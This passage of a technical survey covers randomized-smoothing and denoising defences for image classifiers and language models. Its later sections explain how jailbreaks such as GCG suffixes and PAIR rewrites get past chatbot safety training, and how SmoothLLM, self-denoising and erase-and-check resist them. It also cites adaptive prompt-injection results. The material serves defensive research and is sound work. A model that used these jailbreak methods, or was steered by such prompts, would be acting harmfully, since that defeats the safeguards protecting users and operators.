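Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives this relationship and compares 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with their denoised versions. The Euclidean distance between the two versions and a measure of their visible difference both grew with σ.

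The two errors need different remedies, because a classifier can learn to recognise elephants with smooth skin but should not learn to label a picture of a rhinoceros "elephant".

### Fine-tuning on selected images

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tune the classifier on denoised images but try to leave out the hallucinated ones. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes M denoised copies of each training image, four on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. It keeps the set K of copies to which the classifier gives the correct label y. The main loss covers only these copies:

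$$L_{\text{select}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{z \in K} \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(z), y\big).$$

This selection cannot separate the two errors. If the classifier labels a smooth-skinned elephant "statue", FT-CADIS discards the image, even though the classifier should learn from such images. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, so a discarded image can be used again once the classifier recognises it. If no copy passes, they keep the one with the highest score for y. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, repeating the selection raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 27.3% to 32.4%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 53.4% to 48.1%.

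A second loss applies only to training images whose M copies all pass. For these images, training searches for a small change to the cleaned copies that most alters the classifier's output, then teaches the classifier to resist it. The table shows what each part contributes, measured by certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0.

| Main loss | Adversarial loss | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
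| All copies | None | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| All copies | Only if every copy passes | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Selected copies | Only if every copy passes | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| Selected copies | Every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Most of the improvement at large radii comes from the adversarial loss. Selecting copies for the main loss raises accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1.0 but lowers it by 4.3 points before any attack. Selection matters far more for the adversarial loss. When that loss was applied to every image, the classifier did little better than guessing among ten classes.

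On ImageNet, FT-CADIS reached a certified accuracy of 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 45.8% at 1.5 and 39.4% at 2.0. Its gain over Carlini and colleagues' unchanged classifier was under one percentage point at radius 0.5 and about ten at 2.0, which requires stronger noise and so produces more denoising errors. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems used different classifiers. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had 305 million parameters, while the FT-CADIS classifier had 87 million, of which fine-tuning changed only about 1%.

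FT-CADIS requires the classifier's weights, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to vision services that hide them. A customer of such a service could run the selection step, which needs only labels, but could not train the classifier on the selected images. Certification must count every noisy copy, so the customer also could not discard suspected hallucinations at that stage.

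### Training on the worst denoising errors

The method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* does nearly the opposite. Instead of leaving out denoised images that the classifier gets wrong, it looks for noise that produces them:

1. Add Gaussian noise to a labelled image, denoise it and compute the classifier's loss.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the noise, working back through both the classifier and the diffusion model.
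3. Move every noise value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The step is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 and a twentieth on ImageNet.
4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise and train the classifier to label the result correctly.

The CIFAR-10 comparison used a ResNet-110 and 500 test images. Its middle row is the simpler fine-tuning with ordinary random noise that Carlini and colleagues had tried.

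| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Simply training the classifier on ordinary denoised images produces about two thirds of the gain at radius 0.5 and more than four fifths at radius 1.0. This suggests that an unchanged classifier loses many votes to covariate shift, since this training recovers them without any improvement in the denoiser.

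On ImageNet, adversarial noise again raised certified accuracy more than random noise did. At radius 1.0, accuracy rose from 54% to 59% with random noise and to 64% with adversarial noise. At radius 2.0, it rose from 30% to 39% with random noise and to 40% with adversarial noise. The test used only 100 images, so the advantage of adversarial over random noise was between one and seven images at each radius.

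Training on the hardest images helped here, but Jang and colleagues found that an adversarial loss on every image ruined their classifier. One possible reason for the difference is that they altered the cleaned images directly, which can produce images that no denoiser would return. The later method altered the noise before denoising, so its training images were real denoiser outputs. The number of steps may also matter, since the later method took one step per image and theirs took four on CIFAR-10. Running both attacks on the same classifier would test these explanations.

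This remedy requires access to the classifier's gradients, to find the noise, and to its weights, to train it on the result. A defender who can only query the classifier could estimate the gradients but could not update the weights.

### Looking at the input more than once

Guided denoising leaves the classifier alone. An ordinary diffusion denoiser sees one noisy copy of the input and has to guess whatever the noise has hidden. Shpilevskiy and colleagues instead start from pure noise and consult the input repeatedly as the picture forms. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image $\hat{x}_0$, and the defender moves this prediction towards the actual input x:

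$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\,x.$$

They set s to 0.8 or 0.9. The sampler then mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise.

Using the input more than once can invalidate the certificate, because the attacker's perturbation enters each time. Suppose a defender makes two copies of the input, each with independent noise of σ = 0.5. Averaging them reduces the noise to σ = 0.35, so a certificate that used σ = 0.5 would overstate the radius by 41%. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so a perturbation that changes an early step changes the image on which later steps build.

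Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how to account for this with differential privacy. Their measure is how well an observer who sees a step's output could tell whether the input was x or x + δ. For a step that adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to the input, this depends only on $\|\delta\|/\sigma_i$. They proved that k such steps together give the same radius as a single noisy copy with

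$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/\sigma_i^2}}.$$

This is also the noise left after optimally averaging k independent views. Letting later steps depend on earlier results therefore does not reduce the certified radius. Neither does any processing that does not use the input again, such as further denoising or classification.

This theorem fixes each $\sigma_i$ in advance, but a diffusion model chooses how much noise to add to each pixel from the image it has so far. Shpilevskiy and colleagues handle this with a privacy filter, which keeps a running account for every pixel. If $c_t$ is the weight of the predicted clean image in the next noisy image and $\sigma_t$ is the fresh noise at that pixel, the guided steps must satisfy

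$$\sum_t \frac{s^2 c_t^2}{\sigma_t^2} \le \frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

When a pixel's budget runs out, the process stops using the input at that pixel. The defender can then use the ordinary radius formula with the total σ. The printed pseudocode starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². This is probably a slip. It makes no difference at σ = 1, but at σ = 2 code that follows the pseudocode could overstate the radius by up to 41%, so the starting value is worth checking in any code that reuses the method.

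Guided denoising was tested on 250 ImageNet images with an unchanged classifier. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0, which is the share of images with a correct label and any certificate. DensePure, a method by Xiao and colleagues, takes a vote over several denoised versions of each noisy copy. Here it used five votes instead of 40.

| Method | Queries per noisy copy | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
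|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 1 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure | 5 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided, then one step | 1 | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |
| Guided, then voting | 5 | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

With voting, guidance beats DensePure by three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0, differences that could easily be chance. The version that finishes with a single denoising step is more interesting for a paying customer because it nearly matches DensePure at the two higher noise levels with a fifth of the queries, although the five-vote methods do better at larger radii. Its accuracy before certification at σ = 1.5 was 60.0%, compared with 55.2% for one-step denoising.

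Guidance does not help at σ = 1.0. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that part of the final image comes from the model's own predictions, so it has more detail but may differ from the original. In their example, a blurry dog becomes a detailed cat. The added detail is worth the risk of hallucination under strong noise, but one-step denoising is usually clear enough under weaker noise.

The method needs only labels from the closed model. The defender runs the diffusion model locally, with up to 20 steps for each noisy copy.

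### Choosing the noise level for each image

Less noise also means fewer denoising errors, but it limits the certified radius. A defender might therefore want weak noise for images that are hard to recognise and strong noise for easy ones. However, trying several values of σ on each image and reporting the largest certified radius is unsound.

For example, suppose the procedure chooses σ = 0.25 for an image, and 99% of the votes agree. The formula gives a radius of 0.58, but this certificate assumes that the defender also uses σ = 0.25 on the attacked image. If a perturbation of length 0.1 makes the procedure choose σ = 1.0, the defender counts votes at a noise level the certificate does not cover, and another class may win. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier methods, because the clean and attacked inputs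 must share one noise distribution.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, asked whether a better proof could allow σ to change gradually. When σ differs between the original and attacked images, the boundary of the worst-case region is a sphere instead of flat, which severely limits how much σ can vary. With $p_A$ = 0.999 on CIFAR-10, no certificate is possible if σ at the attacked image is below 95.3% of its value at the original. On ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%.

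The reason is the length of the noise, which on CIFAR-10 is about 13.9 for σ = 0.25 and rarely differs from that by more than 0.5. Lowering σ by 5% shortens it to about 13.2. A worst-case classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels almost every time and return a different label for each. In higher dimensions, the length varies even less relative to its average, so such a classifier could distinguish even smaller differences in σ.

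Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by keeping σ constant around each image. Their proof uses the quantity $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which equals the certified radius R at the original image. While σ stays fixed, this quantity can fall by at most the distance the attacker moves, so it cannot reach zero, where $p_A$ is one half, until the attacker has moved a distance R. If σ is constant only within a distance $R_\sigma$, the argument holds up to the smaller of R and $R_\sigma$. They have also formalised the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

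The separate smoothed classifier that chooses σ also certifies $R_\sigma$. It needs its own fixed σ, which is set at least as high as the largest level it can choose so that it does not limit the final radius. It therefore has to choose a suitable noise level for each image using heavily corrupted copies of that image.

On CIFAR-10, the flexible system chose among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The first four rows of the table use the same unchanged classifier.

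| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Chosen per image | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Chosen per image, classifier fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

A fixed σ of 0.5 with the unchanged classifier beats both flexible systems at every radius in the table except 2.0. On ImageNet, the flexible system is still about four points behind this fixed setting at radius 1.0, even after fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues emphasise their gains over Jeong and Shin's earlier method of varying the noise, but that method also falls below a fixed σ of 0.5 at small and medium radii. The flexible system's advantage is that it covers small and large radii at once. A fixed σ is the better choice for a customer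 who knows which radius matters.

Without fine-tuning, the method needs only labels. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1, but the extra computation runs on the defender's own network and adds no queries. The additional queries are needed earlier, to train the network that chooses σ. Using all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, with 100 copies of each at each of two noise levels, would take 256 million queries. Sun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that a fifth of the training images could be enough.

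### What a query-only defender can use

| Remedy | What it changes | Access it needs | Benefit with queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-CADIS | Classifier | Weights and gradients | None |
| Training on adversarial noise | Classifier | Weights and gradients | None |
| Guided denoising | Denoising | Labels | 4 to 6 points at σ = 1.5 and 2.0, none at σ = 1.0 |
| Noise chosen per image | Noise level | Labels, plus weights if fine-tuned | One system for small and large radii, but lower accuracy than the best fixed σ |

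The query-only defender can therefore use only guided denoising at high noise levels, where fewer than half the images get a correct certified label. Fine-tuning gives larger gains, roughly 6 to 10 points on ImageNet at radius 1.0, but this defender cannot use it.

DensePure, from 2022, may make up for much of that loss. It leaves the classifier unchanged, yet its published ImageNet results at radii 1.0 and 2.0 are higher than those of FT-CADIS. However, DensePure's results required 40 queries per noisy copy. When Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested it with five, it was no better than one-step denoising at σ = 1.0, so a customer on a small budget is unlikely to match the published figures.

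Jeong and Shin fine-tune the denoiser instead of the classifier. They use one loss that pushes the classifier's confidence towards 1 less strongly than cross-entropy does, and another that penalises over-confident samples. The gradients pass through the classifier, so a query-only defender would have to take them from a surrogate or estimate them from the classifier's scores. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* considers training the diffusion model on a stability loss, but rejects the idea because it would take too much computation.

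The evidence for correcting the denoiser is weak so far. Jeong and Shin combine the fine-tuned denoiser with a procedure that selects the largest noise level at which an image can be certified, so the denoiser's contribution can't be separated from their overall results. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a diffusion model through a surrogate, then test it with a different, unchanged classifier while keeping σ fixed. If this recovered even half of the 12 points that ordinary fine-tuning gained on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a customer could get that improvement without any training queries.

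## Masking and self-denoising for language models

A customer of a closed language model can also certify predictions by counting votes, but not under Gaussian noise, which can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot be added to a word. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, but a customer cannot add noise to those, and the distance between two lists does not show how many words an attacker changed. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also calls Gaussian noise ill-defined for tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process. The usual substitute is to hide words at random.

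### Certifying a vote over masked texts

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) make many copies of a text of L words. They keep k randomly chosen words in each copy and replace the others with a mask symbol. A classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

The certificate covers an attacker who replaces up to r words with anything, including misspellings. Unlike earlier certified defences for text, this one does not assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. The certificate compares only texts of equal length, so it does not cover added or deleted words.

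To derive it, apply the same random choice of kept words to the original text and to the altered one. If none of the r altered words is kept, the two masked copies are identical and get the same label. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to keep k words, and $\binom{L-r}{k}$ of them avoid every altered word, so the copies are identical with probability

$$\frac{\binom{L-r}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}} = 1 - \Delta.$$

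In the worst case, all the other copies vote for the winning class before the attack and against it afterwards. The attack can therefore lower the winner's share by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if the share before the attack exceeds 0.5 + Δ.

For example, take a text of 50 words, of which 10 are kept and 2 altered. The probability that the copy contains neither altered word is

$$\frac{\binom{48}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} = \frac{40 \times 39}{50 \times 49} = 0.637.$$

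Δ is then 0.363, so the winning class needs a proven vote share above 0.863. The table lists the required share for other choices with the same text.

| Words kept | 1 word altered | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.900 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.863 | 0.996 | impossible |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.776 | 0.923 |

Like raising σ for images, masking more words lowers the share needed for a given guarantee but leaves the classifier less information. If half the words or more stay visible, a single altered word appears in about half the copies or more, so the bound certifies practically nothing.

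### Why the published figures are too high

Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition. They multiply Δ by β, the probability that a copy gets the winning label given that it contains at least one of the words to be altered. The winning label cannot lose copies that already got a different label, so this refinement is correct if β is known.

However, β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimated it by averaging over random positions, found it close to the overall vote share p, and used p instead. In the example above, this lowers the required share from 0.863 to 0.785.

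An attacker who picks the most informative words can break that guarantee. Suppose "positive" gets 80% of the votes on a film review, including those from every copy that shows "loved", "wonderful" or both. These copies make up 36.3% of the total. If the attacker replaces both words and all these copies switch, the share falls to 43.7% and "positive" loses its majority. Under the estimate, the guaranteed share would have been at least 50.9%. Setting β to 1 avoids the problem.

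The reported figures also seem to be one word too high. The published algorithm raises the count of certified words each time the condition holds and returns the first count at which it fails. The results fit this reading. The paper reports one certified word with only 20% of the words masked, but a single altered word would then appear in about 80% of the copies, so not even a unanimous vote could certify against it. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence with a similar procedure, reports one certified word with only 10% masked.

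In the headline results, more than half the texts withstand any change of five words on AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, and two words on SST-2, which sorts film-review sentences into positive and negative. The AG News result required masking 90% of the words, but accuracy without an attack was still 91.1%, evidently because topics are easy to recognise from a few words. The median text had roughly 44 words, and with both corrections, the five certified words would become about three. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3% at the masking rate that gave two certified words, because a review's sentiment can depend on one or two words that the mask often hides.

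These classifiers were trained on masked text, but a customer of a closed model can't have it trained that way. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank search results.

### A language model as its own denoiser

A language model that has not trained on masked text may do badly on it, just as an ordinary image classifier does badly on noisy pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, let the model repair the text itself. The method needs no training and no separate denoiser:

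1. Mask random words in the text.
2. Prompt the model to replace each mask with a suitable word, showing it one or two completed examples.
3. Send the completed text back to the model and ask for the label.
4. Repeat with new masks and count the labels.

As with an image denoiser, the certificate remains valid because the repair step uses only the masked copy. When few words are left, a model may fill the gaps with text that changes the meaning, so at masking rates of 70% or more, the method deletes the masks and submits the remaining words.

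The experiments used Alpaca, an open language model from 2023, on SST-2 and AG News. Against changes to 5% of the words, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than with plain masking on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative gains, because the test used 100 texts and any difference in percentage points would be a whole number. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) report the same certified results in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*.

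The certified gains for changes of at least one word came from deleting the masks rather than filling them in, apparently because deletion spares the model an unfamiliar symbol. For changes of 5%, the best masking rate for self-denoising was 70% on SST-2 and 80% on AG News, and at those rates the method deleted the masks. Filling them in was best only for changes of 1% to 4% on SST-2 and 1% to 2% on AG News, at masking rates of 50% or less. Masking rates that low can hardly ever certify a single altered word, and in texts this short, changes that small usually amount to less than one word. Both papers also replace β with the vote share, so their certified figures are too high for the reason given above.

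The evidence that filling in masked words helps comes from tests under attack, with 5% of the words masked. The table shows percentage accuracy on 200 texts. DeepWordBug misspells words, and TextBugger also makes other small edits.

| Dataset and method | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Alpaca alone | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| SST-2, masking only | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
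| SST-2, self-denoising | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| AG News, Alpaca alone | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| AG News, masking only | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| AG News, self-denoising | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

Self-denoising improves accuracy under both attacks by 10 to 16 points and barely reduces it when there is no attack. Plain masking gives little protection here. Part of the improvement may come from the model correcting misspellings while it fills in the gaps. If so, self-denoising would be less useful against attacks that substitute real words.

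### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. The GCG attack, for example, uses the gradients of an open model to search for a string of apparent nonsense, which it appends to the request.

The masking certificate is of little use against such a suffix. If the attacker controls 20 words in a 100-word prompt, the bound can certify a prediction only when at most three randomly chosen words are visible, which is too few for a model to answer a question.

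*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes smaller changes and relies on an assumption about the attack. It makes N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20, and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each. The closed model answers every copy. A judge, which can be a list of forbidden phrases or another language model, labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from the majority group.

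The guarantee holds if the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let a be the probability that a random alteration changes at least k of them. The probability that SmoothLLM returns a harmless answer is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and 24 characters are replaced in each of 10 copies, an average of 10 replaced characters per copy are in the suffix. If k is 6, a is 98% and the defence almost never fails. If k is 10, a is 58% and the defence works 80% of the time. If k is 14, a is 6% and the defence almost always fails.

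The procedure doesn't measure k. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images, this guarantee depends on a property of the attacker's suffix, and an attacker who expects SmoothLLM can look for a suffix that survives more changes. Robey and colleagues tried this with a version of GCG adapted to their defence and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. Their result is evidence about one attack and doesn't prove the assumption.

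In SmoothLLM's tests, 98% of GCG's prompts jailbroke Vicuna and 51% jailbroke Llama 2, both open models. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and randomly replaced characters in them. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, and only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The guarantee offers little protection against such attacks because a persuasive paragraph still makes sense after a few characters change.

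Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at any number of changes k. They therefore allow an altered prompt to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives k = 6 for ε = 0.05. They suggest 10 copies for a defence that works at least 95% of the time, though two would be enough by their formula.

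This certificate is more realistic, but its formula requires ε for the particular suffix used in an attack, while the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose 5 suffixes in 100 survive every alteration and the other 95 survive none. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that a vote over 10 copies will stop nearly every attack. But the five robust suffixes would succeed every time, no matter how many copies were used. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies, and they note that their fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks and models.

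### What counts as a successful defence

Altering prompts also reduces accuracy on harmless ones. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that they could avoid such losses on another test by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is harmless. As described, this cannot be safe. The altered copies of a GCG prompt are mostly harmless, so the model would answer the unaltered prompt, which still works as an attack. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead changes the wording while trying to preserve the meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness.

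Ji and colleagues applied self-denoising to the same problem, using 10 copies, a ChatGPT judge and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They counted a defence as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful and refused, so a reply such as "I'm having difficulty understanding your question" counted as a failure. The table lists the two outcomes separately, as percentages, for 50 harmful requests with 30% of the text altered or masked.

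| Attack and defence | Refused as harmful | Not understood | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 24 | 76 | 0 |
| GCG, masking only | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| GCG, self-denoising | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| PAIR, masking only | 66 | 8 | 26 |
| PAIR, self-denoising | 68 | 0 | 32 |

The GCG prompts came from attacks on the undefended model, while PAIR attacked each defended system directly with up to 20 attempts. By the paper's measure, self-denoising is far better than SmoothLLM against GCG. But if confused replies count as safe because they give no harmful help, all three defences stopped every GCG prompt, and self-denoising was no safer than SmoothLLM against PAIR. Its advantage is that the model can still process prompts accurately, which matters most to users with harmless questions. None of these jailbreak results is certified.

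### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a simpler decision, whether to let a prompt through. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To guard against a suffix of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

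If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened texts is the original request. If the filter detects that request, the defense rejects the altered prompt, whatever the suffix contains.

The certified detection rate on harmful prompts is thus at least the filter's detection rate on the same prompts without an attack. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, prompted to classify text, and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned. The 100% was measured on 120 test prompts from the same collection as the training examples, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of requests.

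The guarantee covers only the filter's detection of harmful requests, not whether the closed model answers safely when the filter misses one. It covers tokens added to a harmful request, but not a reworded request, which counts as a new original prompt that the filter may or may not detect. It also does not cover suffixes longer than d, and an attacker has no need to keep suffixes short.

Erase-and-check gives no certificate for safe prompts. The error rate on these prompts matters as much as the certified detection rate, because a filter that labels every prompt harmful would have a certified detection rate of 100% and be useless. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check let through 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem for DistilBERT by including shortened safe prompts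 in its training data.

The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, but the number of texts to check rises steeply. For a prompt of 50 tokens, it is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Anywhere, separately | 3 | 20,876 |
| Anywhere, separately | 6 | 18.3 million |

On the paper's test prompts, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds to cover six separate tokens. The filter runs on the customer's own hardware, so its checks don't query the closed model. Checking a random 30% of the shortened texts still caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes, but it gave no certificate.

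Erase-and-check avoids voting because the attacker wants only one kind of error. Nobody gains much by making a harmless prompt look harmful, so a single alarm can be enough to flag the prompt. This does not work in ordinary classification, where an attacker could benefit from either error.

### Open-ended answers

Vote counting works only when answers fall into a few classes. If a customer asks a chatbot 100 times to summarise a contract, it may produce 100 different summaries, each with one vote. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so one early difference can change everything that follows.

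The usual solution is a judge that sorts the answers into classes, as in SmoothLLM. Any certificate then applies to the judge's verdict. If the judge classifies 95 of 100 summaries as harmless and the vote is certified, the summary the customer receives could still have the wrong payment date. The customer could define narrower classes, such as the date each summary gives, and certify those one at a time, but would need to know in advance which details matter. The judge can also be wrong, and an attacker might find a prompt whose harmful answers it classifies as harmless.

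Most recent work on models behind an interface still certifies labels. *CluCERT* (2025) combines randomized smoothing with a denoising step guided by clustering, and computes the certified radius over a filtered version of the input. An attacker changes the unfiltered text, so the guarantee covers those changes only if the proof also limits how much a few changed words can alter the filter's output.

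Defences for language models have also done badly in re-evaluations. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two re-evaluations, one of eight published defences and one of twelve, in which attacks designed for each defence usually succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Across several defences on a small open model, the strongest attack's success rate averaged 21.7% when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted to the defence. These results weaken any guarantee that assumes future attacks will behave like past ones, but they do not refute a valid certificate.

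### The cost in queries

Certificates for text can need far fewer queries than those for images. In the 50-word example, about 50 unanimous votes are enough to prove that the winning label's share of the votes is above 0.863 at α = 0.001. More votes help when the copies disagree. Zeng and colleagues used 6,000 copies per text, and the self-denoising experiments used 500. Filling in the masks doubles the calls, so 500 copies take 1,000.

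Each call can also cost more than labelling an image, because the price of generated text usually depends on its length. SmoothLLM with 10 copies generates 10 full answers, though the user reads only one, and using a paid model as the judge adds 10 more calls. Generating 10 answers may be affordable when each is a one-word label, but for a long report it multiplies the main expense by ten. Self-denoising adds another call per copy to rewrite the prompt.

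*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation and carry a marginal guarantee, which limits how often certificates are wrong across many inputs instead of covering each input separately. This could suit a customer who wants to know how robust a service is on ordinary traffic, but it protects a single important document less well, especially if an attacker can choose which document to send.

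## Noise and denoising defences without a certificate

A smoothed prediction typically takes 100 queries, and a certificate takes many more. Some defences leave the model unchanged and use only one query per answer, but they don't certify that answer. Diffusion purification cleans each input with a diffusion model. Others add a little noise to each input or alter the returned scores, so that an attacker learns less from each query. Stronger attacks have cut the original robustness figures for several of these defences by a third or more.

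### One noisy copy and no vote

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purification method. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the input, removes it with a pretrained diffusion model over many small steps, and sends the result to the classifier. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognisable.

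Certified diffusion denoising uses the same operations as DiffPure but repeats them and counts the labels. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's main setting corresponds to σ of about 0.17. If a customer ran it 100 times and got the same label each time, the vote would certify a radius of 0.26. DiffPure runs once, so it gives no radius, and sending the same image again can produce a different label.

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems, but neither is a certificate. The first shows that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise is added. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the original, but the bound is always at least the length of the attacker's perturbation, and it grows with the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image at the setting above, the bound is more than 13, while the certificates discussed so far cover radii of about 1. An image that far away could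 easily belong to another class.

The evidence for DiffPure is therefore its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. Nie and colleagues measured this on 512 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-50, it was 40.93%.

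DiffPure also does not depend on knowing the type of attack. In a test with slightly warped images, accuracy was 55.0% with DiffPure and 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on pixel changes.

### What stronger attacks found

An attacker who knows about DiffPure needs gradients through the whole denoising process, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and an inaccurate gradient makes an attack look weaker than it is.

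Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed attack gradients directly through a shortened version of the denoising process and averaged them over several random runs. This reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the same kind of attack with adjoint gradients. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. DISCO, which purifies images without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

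*ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient with a different memory-saving method and measured a robust accuracy of 41% to 46%, depending on how DiffPure removed the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites evidence that the original 70.64% was an overestimate and notes the concern that randomness hides gradients from the attacks used in testing.

Randomness seems to explain much of the overestimate. In Nie and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy was 39.86% when denoising added no fresh random noise, 31 points below the random version. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, the random version was less than five points more accurate with 100 denoising steps and no more accurate with 10. Most of the original 31-point gap probably arose because the earlier attack worked poorly against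 random defences.

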